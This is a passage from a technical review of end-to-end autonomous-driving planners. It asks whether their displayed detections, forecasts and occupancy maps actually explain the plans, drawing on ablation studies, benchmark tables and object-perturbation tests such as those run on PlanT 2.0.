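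The ego query first attends to the object queries and then to the map queries. A small network takes the two resulting versions of the ego query, the navigation command and, optionally, the ego vehicle's current state, and outputs a trajectory. Unlike UniAD's planner, this planner doesn't attend to the BEV features, so all its information about the surroundings comes through the object and map queries.

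Part of the decoded output does enter the planner. When the ego query attends to the object queries, the network also supplies each object's estimated position, so that the planner can tell where the object is relative to the car. If the display shows a cyclist 12 metres ahead, the planner receives that estimate along with the cyclist's object query. This structure supports the claim that the planner uses the cyclist's position, but it doesn't show how much the position matters, and it doesn't support the same claim about her predicted path.

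Predicted paths and map lines do constrain the plan during training. For each future moment, software measures the distance d between the planned position and the nearest road user on its most likely path. If d is less than a safe distance δ, the software adds a penalty of δ − d. For example, if δ is 3 metres and d is 2 metres, the penalty is 1. The software calculates separate penalties for distances along and across the road, because cars can drive side by side but need more room in front. Two further penalties keep the plan away from the road boundary and aligned with the lane.

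Jiang and colleagues describe these as explicit planning constraints and say that using trajectories keeps "great interpretability". All three operate only during training, so if the display later shows the planned trajectory crossing a cyclist's predicted path, none of them changes the plan. UniAD's final step would at least push the plan away from the cyclist's predicted occupancy.

VAD has queries for road users, dividers, boundaries and crossings, but none for traffic lights. If a red light makes the car stop, information about the light must have reached the planner inside a query that the display shows as something else, such as a pedestrian crossing or a waiting car. The boxes and lines decoded from the queries would then omit some of the information the planner receives about the car's surroundings, even though the queries contain all of it.

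### What a correct box can leave out

A decoder turns a query into far fewer numbers. In UniAD, a query has 256 numbers, while a box needs only about ten, for position, size, heading and speed. Many different queries must therefore produce the same box. In symbols, with q₁ and q₂ for two queries, D for the decoder and P for the planner:

D(q₁) = D(q₂), but P(q₁) ≠ P(q₂)

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass a van parked at the kerb. The correct box is the same whether the van's indicator is flashing or off, because the van's position, size and speed are the same. But the indicator helps to predict whether the van will pull out, so training tends to store that information in the query. The planner might then slow from 10 metres per second to 7 when the indicator is flashing and keep its speed when it is off. The box would be accurate, but a passenger couldn't tell from it why the car slowed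 down.

Also displaying predicted paths would help, since a path leading out from the kerb would reveal part of what the query contains, though perhaps not all of it. For example, a taxi and a delivery van could each have a 30% chance of pulling out, yet the planner might have learned to leave more room beside the taxi because passengers open its doors. Designers could add outputs for doors and other details, but they could be certain that the display covered everything the planner used only if the planner took only those outputs as input. PlanT, which plans from a list of objects, comes closer to this.

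A plan can also be reasonable when the detections are wrong, as in cases Hu and colleagues report where the headings of UniAD's boxes were far off. Either the errors didn't matter in those cases, or the planner had better information than the boxes showed.

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, measured how much worse a planner does with boxes than with queries. They cut the link from the BEV features to the planner in a modified UniAD. When the planner received the motion module's boxes, its plans were on average 1.10 metres from the human driver's path and collided in 0.97% of cases. With the same module's queries, the figures were 0.54 metres and 0.14%, almost the same as with the BEV features. Queries also did better than the readable map and the readable occupancy.

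So the queries contained something useful that the boxes lacked, but the experiment doesn't identify what, and it may not have been anything as specific as an indicator light. Part of the advantage may come from information about the ego vehicle rather than other road users, because UniAD's motion module also carries the ego query, and on nuScenes a planner can get close to the human path from the ego vehicle's past motion alone. The result also comes from open-loop tests of a network that learned to plan from boxes, so it doesn't show that a planner with well-designed costs for each box would do as badly.

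### PARA-Drive returns to side outputs

Weng and colleagues asked which links between UniAD's modules were necessary. They found that a planner needed none of them if it received good BEV features. In their design, PARA-Drive, separate modules for mapping, motion, occupancy and planning all attend to the same BEV grid and pass nothing to one another.

The planner's only inputs are the BEV features and data about the ego vehicle, such as the navigation command and, optionally, its speed and past path, so engineers can switch off the other three modules while the car is driving without changing the planned trajectory. Switching them off makes PARA-Drive nearly three times as fast as UniAD, so it can replan more often. Weng and colleagues suggest running these modules only when they are needed for interpretability, safety checks or the passenger's display.

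Weng and colleagues say the extra speed comes without compromising interpretability. That is true if interpretability means that the outputs are available and accurate. But the planner works just as well with the modules that produce them turned off, so it doesn't use these outputs, and they can't completely explain its plans. Its boxes are side outputs, like those of the 2019 planner. However, leaving any of the other tasks out of training did make the plans worse.

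PARA-Drive gives an engineer less to inspect than the 2019 planner did, because it outputs the planned positions directly, without cost maps that score the alternatives.

A safety check could make the occupancy output part of PARA-Drive's decision. Software would compare each plan with the predicted occupancy and reject any plan that overlapped with it. A log could then record that the car braked because the check had rejected its original plan. As with UniAD's final step, this would explain the correction but not why the planner produced the original plan.

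### The designs of 2025 and 2026

Later query-based planners differ mainly in which vectors can exchange information, and when. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several of them. PPAD alternates between refining the forecasts and refining the plan, and GraphAD arranges moving and fixed objects in a graph. VADv2 produces a range of possible trajectories, which Guan and colleagues describe as probabilistic planning. If VADv2 gave 60% to waiting and 40% to going, for example, seeing those probabilities would tell a person more about the decision than seeing only the chosen path, but it wouldn't show what made waiting more likely.

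*DriveTransformer* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed order of tasks. At every stage of the network, the queries for all tasks attend to each other and directly to the sensor features, and the network stores past queries as a record of earlier moments. The planner can therefore use the cyclist's query, so the plan may depend on information that also produced her box. The planner can also get information about her from the sensor features or from a stored query. This design doesn't establish that the planner uses her box, or that the displayed outputs show everything that influenced the plan.

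Other recent planners use diffusion, a method that generates a trajectory by repeatedly correcting a rough or random one. In simplified form, each correction is:

τₖ₋₁ = τₖ + g(τₖ, k, z)

Here τₖ is the trajectory with k corrections left, g is a trained network, and z is the network's information about the scene. Starting from different random trajectories can lead to different sensible plans, such as passing a cyclist or waiting behind her. DiffusionDrive shortens the process by starting from typical trajectories. Its successor, DiffusionDriveV2 (cited in *PlanContext*, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, which trains a network with rewards for good results.

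A person could watch the trajectory take shape over the corrections, but would see only how the plan changed. Whether detections help explain the plan depends on z. If z consists of object queries, the planner is in the same position as VAD, and if it consists of BEV features, the same position as PARA-Drive. *UniTeD* (2026) uses diffusion for both perception and planning, but as with *GEM*, producing the two together doesn't by itself make the plan depend on the displayed output.

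Vision-language-action models depart further from the original sequence of detection, prediction and planning. They adapt a model trained on images and text so that it also outputs driving actions. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Some models map their inputs directly to actions, without a separate detection stage. DriveVLM instead describes the scene, analyses it and then plans in steps of increasing detail. A second, faster network handles real-time control because DriveVLM's language model is slow.

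Readers don't need to know any engineering to understand written reasoning. These models typically generate output piece by piece, and each piece can draw on everything before it, so a sentence like "cyclist ahead, slow down" can affect the trajectory only if the model writes it first. Even then, the trajectory can also draw directly on the images, so the car might slow down for a red light that the text never mentions. In a system that pairs a slow language model with a fast network, the text may also describe a moment that has already passed, because the fast network can act again before the language model finishes its next description.

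The table below compares the designs by what their structure allows. It omits DTPP, GameFormer and INTERACT because they start from objects detected by other software, so they can't be used to show what bypasses a detector. "Everything" in the last column means the plan doesn't depend on the displayed output at all.

| Design | What a person can see | What the planner reads | What bypasses the displayed output |
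|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | Steering direction | Camera and range images | No intermediate output to bypass |
| 2019 neural motion planner | Boxes with one forecast each; cost maps | Cost maps | For the boxes, everything; for the cost maps, nothing once the candidates are set |
| Lift, Splat, Shoot | Cost map | Cost map | Nothing once the candidates are set |
| DSDNet | Boxes; possible paths with probabilities | Collision probabilities; a learned cost | Anything in the learned cost, such as a pedestrian |
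| Deep Structured Reactive Planning | Forecasts for each candidate plan | Those forecasts; learned costs | Anything in the learned costs |
| LookOut | Boxes; 15 futures of the scene | Those futures; map, route and lights | Nothing about other road users |
| P3 | Occupancy by category | Occupancy; map, route and lights | Nothing about other road users |
| MP3 | Road layout, occupancy and motion | The same outputs; the command | Nothing about other road users |
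| QuAD | Occupancy at any chosen point | Occupancy near the candidates; lane map | Nothing about other road users |
| UniAD | Boxes, forecasts, map and occupancy | Ego queries, BEV features and command; occupancy in the final step | Anything in the ego queries or BEV features |
| VAD | Boxes, forecasts and map lines | Object and map queries with decoded positions; command | Anything in the queries that the decoders leave out |
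| PARA-Drive | Boxes, forecasts, map and occupancy | BEV features; ego vehicle data | Everything |
| DriveTransformer | Outputs decoded from the task queries | Other tasks' queries, sensor features and past queries | Anything in those queries or features beyond the decoded outputs |
| Diffusion planners | Boxes, if the design keeps detection | Object queries, BEV features or both | Anything in them that the boxes leave out |
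| Vision-language-action models | Written reasoning, in some designs | Images, instructions and any text already written | Anything in the images that the text leaves out |

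## Do the intermediate outputs matter? Ablations and driving tests

A planner's structure shows which outputs could affect the plan, but not how much each one does. Ablations can help measure that.

Researchers can run an ablation during training or afterwards, and the results mean different things. If a second network trained without the detection task drives worse, learning to detect objects helped the planner, though perhaps only by improving the features that the planner and the detector share. If the plans change when researchers withhold one of the trained network's outputs from the planner during driving, the planner was using that output. The two results can differ, as they did for Weng and colleagues' PARA-Drive, which planned worse when trained without the other tasks but not when the same modules were switched off after training.

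Either way, the result is usually an average. Suppose a planner collides in 20 of 1,000 simulated scenes with its forecasts and in 30 without them. The forecasts prevented a net ten collisions, but they might have prevented 15 and caused five. In most scenes, the car drove safely with or without them. The totals don't show whether the forecasts mattered in any one scene. To find out, someone would have to rerun that scene.

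An ablation can also make a part look less important than it was in the full model. A network trained without a detector may learn to avoid cars in some other way, and a planner with two cost terms for the same hazard may drive almost as well without one of them.

### The 2019 planner with and without detection

Zeng and colleagues trained several versions of their 2019 planner, whose boxes and costs come from separate branches. The versions differ in whether training included the detection and forecasting loss, how many LiDAR sweeps the network received, and whether the planning loss included the penalty for breaking traffic rules or hitting other vehicles. The conference paper and the preprint give the same open-loop results:

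| Detection loss | Rule penalty | LiDAR sweeps | Collisions within 2 s (%) | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Touching a solid yellow line within 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 0.23 | 1.42 | 3.85 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 3.26 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 2.99 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 3.09 |

Zeng and colleagues comment that the version trained without labelled boxes "performs worse". It does perform worse than the full planner, but the full planner also had the rule penalty. The first two rows differ only in the detection loss, so comparing them is fairer. Learning to detect vehicles left the three-second collision rate almost unchanged and slightly raised the two-second rate. The paper gives no margins of error, so neither difference means much.

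Adding the penalty then cut collisions by almost half. To apply it, the training software needs the other vehicles' positions, which presumably come from the same labelled boxes that train the detector. So the labels probably made the planner safer, mainly by showing which trajectories would cause collisions. Teaching the network to draw boxes probably helped only slightly, if at all. The penalty also covers breaches of traffic rules, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of penalizing those from the effect of penalizing collisions.

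No version had the penalty without the detection loss, so the penalty may work well only in a network that has also learned to find vehicles. If that version had also reached 0.78%, the detector would have contributed nothing to avoiding collisions, whereas if it had reached only 1.2%, most of the improvement would have depended on having both the penalty and the detection loss.

Learning to detect vehicles may also have helped the planner avoid solid yellow lines. The share of plans touching one fell from 3.85% to 3.26% when the network also learned detection, although vehicle boxes contain no information about lane markings. A likely explanation is that the extra task gave the shared backbone more to learn from.

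Sharing a backbone with the planner did not noticeably reduce detection accuracy. A version that only detected vehicles and forecast their motion scored 81.3 for detection, compared with 81.1 for the full planner, and its forecasts were slightly less accurate. This experiment gives no evidence that the detector's boxes made the car safer.

### How much P3 gains from reading its forecasts

Sadat and colleagues' open-loop tests also included PLT, which computes its collision costs from the predicted trajectories of detected objects. Its plans collided in 2.94% of cases, compared with 1.78% for P3 and 5.22% for the 2019 planner.

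PLT trains its detection and prediction modules separately from its planner, a weakness that end-to-end training was supposed to fix. It still collided less often than the 2019 planner, which learned everything together but didn't use its own forecasts. That fits the view that using the forecasts matters. However, PLT's hand-designed costs for comfort, lanes and traffic rules may also have helped, as may its slower driving, since a planner that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something. In five seconds, the 2019 planner covered 31.7 metres along the route on average, compared with 28.0 for PLT and 27.6 for P3.

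A second experiment changes less at a time. It compares five variants, of which the first is PLT and the last is P3:

| What the collision cost uses | Training | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Collisions within 5 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted trajectories of detected objects | Separate | 0.40 | 2.94 |
| Predicted trajectories of detected objects | Joint | 0.32 | 2.21 |
| Occupancy drawn from those trajectories | Separate | 0.22 | 2.36 |
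| Occupancy predicted directly | Separate | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| Occupancy predicted directly | Joint | 0.17 | 1.78 |

The third variant starts from the same kind of forecasts as the first but draws them onto a grid before the planner uses them. That change alone reduced the five-second collision rate from 2.94% to 2.36%. Predicting occupancy directly, without a detector, reduced it to 1.96%, and training the planner and predictor together reduced it to 1.78%. Half of the total 1.16-percentage-point improvement therefore came from changing the form of the forecasts given to the planner.

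The drop from 2.36% to 1.96% is relevant to the argument for occupancy maps, because the third variant still starts from a list of detected objects and the fourth doesn't. A half-hidden cyclist below the detection threshold can affect only the fourth. But the fourth variant also forecasts motion differently and has separate categories for oncoming, parked and hidden vehicles, so the threshold may account for only part of the 0.4-point difference.

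All five variants compute the plan from a readable output. Comparing them shows which kind of output leads to better driving, but not how the planner would drive without any readable output.

Sadat and colleagues ran P3 and the jointly trained trajectory variant in closed loop on 80 simulated 15-second scenes. In each scene, one or two vehicles that had been hidden from view moved onto a path that conflicted with the ego vehicle's and did not react to it. The planner received simulated LiDAR data and replanned every tenth of a second. The trajectory variant collided in 18.5% of runs and P3 in 9.8%, or about 15 scenes versus eight. With so few scenes, much of that gap could be chance. The scenes also favor P3, which has an occupancy category for hidden vehicles, and P3 drove about 5% slower on average.

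### QuAD's closed-loop results

Biswas and colleagues tested QuAD, which looks up occupancy only near its candidate trajectories, against five other planners. They used a simulator built by their employer, the self-driving company Waabi, which generates both the LiDAR data and the behaviour of other drivers. Their harder set of highway scenarios includes sudden cut-ins, blocked lanes and difficult merges. An expert planner with access to every simulated driver's true position and intentions provided the driving that the others learned to imitate.

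In the table below, a success is a scenario in which the car reaches its goal without a collision or traffic violation. A violation means crossing a lane boundary, breaking the speed limit, leaving the road or colliding. A close call means that at some point the car's plan and another vehicle's plan would have led to a collision in under two seconds. Progress is the distance travelled without leaving the road.

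| Planner | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Close call (%) | Violation (%) | Progress (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 454 |
| QuAD | 84.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 431 |
| P3 | 76.3 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 436 |
| OccFlow | 60.5 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 36.8 | 385 |
| 2019 planner | 51.6 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 338 |
| PlanT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 63.7 | 332 |
| CIL | 0.0 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 100.0 | 65 |

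OccFlow combines the occupancy network of Mahjourian and colleagues with a planner that scores sampled trajectories. PlanT plans from a list of detected objects, and CIL (conditional imitation learning) maps sensor data and a command directly to a trajectory. The collision rates are consistent with a total of 190 scenarios, which would mean that QuAD collided in four and P3 in 13.

QuAD and P3, which plan from occupancy, had the highest success rates in the table, but differences in training may have contributed. Biswas and colleagues set the cost weights of QuAD, P3 and OccFlow using only dangerous scenarios, while the other three planners learned everything at once from a mixture of ordinary and dangerous driving.

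In another experiment, QuAD's cost weights came from an even mixture of the two kinds of scenario, and it collided in 8.9% of the hard tests instead of 1.6%. That is much closer to the 2019 planner's 14.2%, so a large part of the gap between the two designs may come from the training data. The version of QuAD in the table also had an extra round of training in situations that its own driving had led to, but this matters less because QuAD collided in only 1.6% of scenarios without it.

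PlanT collided less often than the 2019 planner, but it broke a traffic rule in most scenarios. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to its way of generating trajectories, which doesn't start from the lanes as QuAD's does. PlanT's low success rate therefore doesn't show that lists of objects are a poor basis for planning. CIL's collision rate understates how badly it drove, because it left the road early and there was little to hit there.

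The comparison among QuAD, P3 and OccFlow is more informative, because all three score sampled trajectories using predicted occupancy and use similar two-stage training. They differ mainly in the network that predicts the occupancy, yet their collision rates ranged from 2.1% to 30.5%. If the occupancy had little influence on the plan, changing that network should not have made so much difference.

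Open-loop tests, in which the expert drives, would have largely hidden that difference. In those tests, on the same kind of scenario, 1.4% of P3's planned trajectories and 2.9% of OccFlow's overlapped with another vehicle's movements. When the planners drove, the figures rose to 8.3% and 28.0%, while QuAD's rose from zero to 1.0%. OccFlow's predictions seem to have been adequate near the expert's path but poor in the situations its own driving produced.

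Biswas and colleagues also removed QuAD's costs one at a time, which comes closest to testing whether the plan depends on the readable output. Without the collision cost, the share of scenarios with a collision rose by 5.3 percentage points. Removing any one of the other seven costs did not raise that share. The occupancy network, the candidates and the remaining costs were still in place, so the planner must have been avoiding some collisions because of the occupancy inside the car's box.

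Even this experiment probably understates the effect of occupancy, because QuAD's costs for driving too close to other vehicles use the same occupancy network. When the collision cost is removed, these costs still steer the car away from occupied places. Removing them alone slightly reduced collisions, but that result doesn't show how much they help when the collision cost is missing. The published table doesn't include a test with both removed, which would show how well QuAD drives without any occupancy.

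### UniAD's tasks, and a step that can be switched off

Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of tasks to see how each task affected the plan. Like other ablations during training, this can show whether learning a task helps the planner, but not whether the planner uses the boxes or map that the task produces.

The evidence came from open-loop tests. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that Hu and colleagues had not demonstrated UniAD in closed loop. It was therefore still unclear whether the tasks help when a car's own errors affect the situations it faces next.

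One part of UniAD permits a cleaner experiment. Researchers can switch off the final step, which moves the trajectory away from predicted occupancy, without retraining anything. Li and colleagues did so, using the trained network that Hu and colleagues had released:

| UniAD | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Running into the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the final step | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
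| With the final step | 0.77 | 0.51 | 7.83 |

These are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds. The step reduced collisions with other road users, so the planner gets some benefit from its occupancy output here. But plans ran into the edge of the road more than four times as often, because the step uses the occupied cells and the original trajectory but not the map. The display could correctly explain such a swerve by showing the occupied cells, even if the swerve was a bad decision.

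### Planners that hardly need to look

UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive were all tested open-loop on nuScenes, where a network without sensors, built by Zhai and colleagues, also scored well. They added its inputs one group at a time. When the network was given only the car's past path, its planned path was on average 0.97 metres from the human driver's, and 0.49% of its plans collided. When it was also given acceleration, speed and a navigation command, it came closer to the human path than VAD did, and its collision rate fell to 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD. Zhai and colleagues point out that this gap in collision rate amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

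The command given to their network partly reveals the path it has to reproduce, because the software derives the command from the recording. It is "turn left" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the left in the following three seconds. The network also gets help from the human driver's past path, whereas a planner on the road would have only its own. Zhai and colleagues call the network an impractical toy and expect planners that perceive the road to eventually perform better.

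Li and colleagues repeated the experiment without the past path and scored all the planners with the same software. They checked for collisions on a grid with 10-centimetre cells to avoid counting false ones. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the command and the ego status, meaning the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning. They also built BEV-Planner, which predicts a trajectory from camera features without learning to detect anything.

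| Planner | Ego status | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Running into the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
| BEV-Planner | Yes | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |

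With ego status, the planners all had nearly the same collision rate, whether they detect objects, only see the road, or do neither. Without it, BEV-Planner did better than UniAD and VAD on distance and collisions, despite having no detector. Ego status also affected UniAD's results in a way that was easy to miss. The released version doesn't give it to the planning module but uses it to build the BEV grid, and this alone cut the average distance from 1.03 to 0.66 metres.

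UniAD does better in the last column, where its plans ran into the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP's. This is some evidence that the cameras and the tasks UniAD learned helped with something the usual two measures miss. But UniAD learns to map the road as well as to detect vehicles, so the advantage may not come from its detection boxes.

Li and colleagues then degraded the camera images given to a trained VAD that also received ego status. Simulated rain lowered its detection score from 45.5 to 29.1 out of 100, but its average collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.29%. With blank images, VAD's detections collapsed, but its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A version of VAD with working cameras but no ego status in its planner did worse, at 0.72 metres.

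Blanking the images raised collisions within three seconds from 0.67% to 1.21%, but false speed readings had a far larger effect. Halving the reported speed, with the images unchanged, produced plans that were 3.19 metres from the human path on average, and a reported speed of 100 metres per second produced plans that were 208 metres away. The boxes were as accurate as before in both cases, so a passenger would have seen a correct display while the car planned to drive at an absurd speed.

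### Does better detection lead to better plans?

These results weaken a common argument for learning detection and planning together, which is that adding or improving a perception task lowered the planner's error on nuScenes. Suppose a better detector reduces a planner's average distance from the human path from 0.40 to 0.36 metres. If a network without cameras reaches 0.35, the improvement may be unrelated to detecting other vehicles more accurately. If the better detector instead leaves the error unchanged, the test scenes may have been too easy for detection to matter.

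It would be a mistake to conclude that perception is useless for planning, and one experiment shows why. Li and colleagues added a mapping task to BEV-Planner, without ego status. On average the result looked bad, with collisions rising from 0.59% to 0.89%. They then separated the test by navigation command:

| Command | Collisions without the mapping task (%) | Collisions with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
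| Go straight | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Turn left or right | 2.25 | 0.78 |

Learning the map cut collisions in turns by almost two-thirds, but turns make up only 13% of the test data, so the worse results on straight roads outweighed the improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that lane information adds little on a straight road and may even interfere. The same network could have shown an average improvement in a city with more junctions.

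In the same experiment, after accounting for the mapping version's better starting weights, the mapping task nearly doubled the distance from the human path (from 0.52 to 0.96 metres) but reduced the share of plans that ran into the road edge from 3.71% to 2.60%. A reader who saw only the distance and collision results would conclude that mapping was harmful.

The objection about ego status applies less to the 2019 planner's ablation, because its test recordings were harder to plan for without sensors. On those recordings, the planner that only extrapolated the car's past motion collided more than twice as often as the full planner. Detection had room to reduce collisions, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence than a similar result on nuScenes would be.

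Closed-loop tests also suggest that hand-labelled boxes are not essential. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* presents UAD, a planner trained without hand-labelled 3D boxes. In open-loop tests, 0.43% of its plans collided by the three-second mark, against 0.71% for UniAD. On long routes in the CARLA simulator, it completed 19 percentage points more of the route than VAD. Its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions and is out of 100, was 41 points higher. UAD differs from VAD in many ways besides not using these labels, so the result doesn't show that the labels did harm.

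### Newer benchmarks

The field has moved some way towards tests that require a planner to perceive its surroundings. Bench2Drive tests planners in closed-loop simulation, while NAVSIM lies between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The original version of NAVSIM simulates the ego vehicle following its plan for a few seconds while other road users move as they did in the recording.

Better driving tests do not necessarily show whether intermediate outputs matter. Jia and colleagues report that DriveTransformer, whose task queries all exchange information and read the sensor features directly, achieved the best results of its time on both Bench2Drive and nuScenes. They argue that the usual sequence of perception, prediction and planning accumulates errors and makes training unstable. But their design changes the order of the tasks, the planner's access to the sensors and its memory of earlier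 moments at once. A high score shows that the combination drives well, but not whether the planner would drive differently if its detected boxes were wrong.

Researchers also still use open-loop results on nuScenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods that improve driving models after their initial training, lists nuScenes among the common benchmarks, along with a Waymo dataset that has one score based partly on human raters' preferences. The survey recommends treating open-loop scores as supplementary evidence and cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that standard open-loop tests can hide failures that appear once the planner is driving.

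Researchers could test directly whether a planner uses an output by running the same trained planner twice on every route of a closed-loop benchmark, and removing or altering only that output in the second run. For VAD, they could shift the decoded positions that its planner receives and leave the object queries unchanged. Because almost any interference may change how a car drives, they would also need a control that disturbs the planner equally without using the output's content, like the one in Jain and colleagues' study of written facts.

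## Changing the input: objects moved or removed, image regions masked

To find out why a car braked at one particular junction, researchers can rerun the planner on that moment with one thing in its input changed and everything else kept the same. If they delete an object, one way to compute its relevance is:

R(i) = Σₖ ‖wₖ − wₖ⁻ⁱ‖

Here wₖ is the planned position at step k, wₖ⁻ⁱ is the position planned for that step after the software deletes object i, and the bars denote the distance between them. Suppose a cyclist is ahead, and the car's planned positions for the next four steps are 4, 7, 9 and 10 metres down the road. With the cyclist deleted, they are 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. The differences of 1, 3, 6 and 10 metres add up to 20, which is the cyclist's relevance. If deleting a parked van changes none of the positions, the van's relevance is 0.

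An object is hard to remove without changing the rest of the input. To delete a cyclist from a camera image, software has to fill in whatever was behind her. Deleting her from a LiDAR sweep leaves a gap where the laser would have hit the road or a wall. If the planner's input is a list of objects, the software only has to delete one entry.

### A planner that receives a list of boxes

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) is a planner of this kind for the CARLA simulator. Its list has one box for each vehicle within 30 metres and one for each of the next two stretches of the route. Six numbers describe each vehicle's two-dimensional position relative to the ego vehicle and its heading, width, length and speed. The only other input is the colour of the next traffic light. A transformer combines the boxes, and a decoder turns the result into the ego vehicle's next four positions.

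PlanT learned from about 95 hours of driving by a rule-based expert. On demanding CARLA routes, it scored 81 out of 100, close to the expert's 77. Those tests used boxes from the simulator. With boxes from a detector, PlanT scored 58, so experiments on the simulator's boxes show how the planner behaves when perception is perfect.

Renz and colleagues ranked vehicles by attention weights in PlanT and by deletion in a second planner, PlanCNN, which receives the same boxes drawn as an image. For PlanCNN, they deleted one vehicle at a time and noted which deletion changed the plan most. They then let the expert drive with only that vehicle visible. The expert kept 83% of its normal score, compared with 29% when only the nearest vehicle was visible. Deletion therefore usually found a vehicle that mattered for safe driving. This is slightly different from showing why PlanCNN acted as it did, because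 the test measures which vehicles the expert needs to take into account.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds moving pedestrians, roadworks, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights to the list. The new planner also receives a coarse picture of the surrounding roads and has a forward range of up to 100 metres. It learned from another rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, and scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, compared with the expert's 97.0.

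A screen could show everything PlanT 2.0 receives about its surroundings, but that input leaves out fences. The object list has no entries for them, and the road picture is too coarse to show them. In one scenario, oncoming vehicles drift into the ego vehicle's lane on a road with a fence beside it. The expert allows for the fence, but PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hits it.

### What PlanT 2.0 did when the boxes moved

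PlanT 2.0 normally drives around roadworks that block the ego vehicle's lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when they put the roadworks beside the road. When they left the warning sign in the lane but deleted the cones behind it, the planner drove straight at the sign.

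The training data explains this. CARLA's roadworks vary little and always have cones behind the sign, so swerving whenever cones appeared worked as well in training as checking whether something was in the way. Training therefore did not require the planner to learn the more general rule.

The planner's swerve was also too rigid. It planned a good path around the roadworks from a moderate distance, but when the researchers moved the car closer, the planned lane change was no sharper and the path ran into the obstacle. The expert makes nearly the same lane change every time, so the recordings contain few examples of a sharper one.

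Another test rotated the ego vehicle in place while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. When the car faced straight ahead, the planner kept it waiting. Once the car had been rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming traffic was still there. This happened in all four scenarios tested.

PDM-Lite starts to turn out of its lane only when the road is clear, and the training data includes only successful drives. In those recordings, a car at an angle to its lane nearly always had a clear road ahead, so the angle was a reliable sign that it was safe to go. The researchers had included training examples in which they shifted and rotated the car slightly, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

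A fourth failure involved a parked car that pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues varied the distance between the two cars at one such moment. As the gap shrank towards 6 metres, the planner correctly slowed down. Below 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 kilometres per hour and hit the car.

The cause is partly how CARLA stages the event. The arrangement of parked cars in this scenario is unique, so the planner learned to recognize it and brake before anything moved. But CARLA times the parked car's exit by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays the exit. The ego vehicle then ends up close to a car that is still parked. The training data contains no late cut-ins, so the planner had no examples of waiting at that distance.

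PlanT 2.0's response to a pedestrian also depends on the speed limit, which a deletion test would not reveal. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 kilometres per hour, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian each time. The planner doesn't receive the car's current speed, so it apparently infers the speed from the limit and allows for the longer braking distance of a faster car. The researchers had tried adding the current speed in early experiments, but the planner drove worse. They attribute this to causal confusion, in which a network bases its actions on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it.

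### The right object and the wrong rule

A passenger who saw PlanT 2.0 drive around roadworks would say that it swerved because they were in the way. A deletion test would seem to agree, because the planner goes straight on without the cones. But the roadworks can be the cause of the swerve without the planner checking whether they block the lane. The two rules below give the same answer in an ordinary deletion test and differ only when the roadworks change in some other way:

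| Scene | Rule: swerve if something blocks the lane | Rule: swerve if there are cones |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks in the car's lane | Swerve | Swerve |
| Roadworks deleted | Go straight | Go straight |
| Roadworks in the opposite lane | Go straight | Swerve |
| Roadworks beside the road | Go straight | Swerve |
| Warning sign in the lane, cones deleted | Swerve | Go straight |

PlanT 2.0 followed the second rule in each of the last three scenes. Its boxes are readable and complete, and the network uses them, but they don't show which rule it applies. DSDNet, LookOut and P3 have an advantage because part of the rule is written in their cost functions.

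Moving an object can reveal more about the rule a planner follows than deleting it, but the researcher has to choose the right move. Gerstenecker and colleagues could guess which moves to try because they knew how the expert drove and how CARLA sets up its scenarios. Their tests cover only a handful of scenes, so the results show that these shortcuts exist but not how often they affect driving.

Gerstenecker and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for camera and LiDAR planners in CARLA, since most of the failures come from training data that such planners share. They are less confident about driving outside CARLA. Real roadworks vary far more than simulated ones, and human drivers don't all change lanes at the same angle, so a planner trained on real recordings would probably learn different shortcuts.

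### Deleting vehicles that people judged irrelevant

A good planner should ignore a car parked two streets away. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested whether forecasting models ignore such irrelevant road users. Five people watched each 20-second recording from a Waymo vehicle and marked every road user that influenced the vehicle at any point. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

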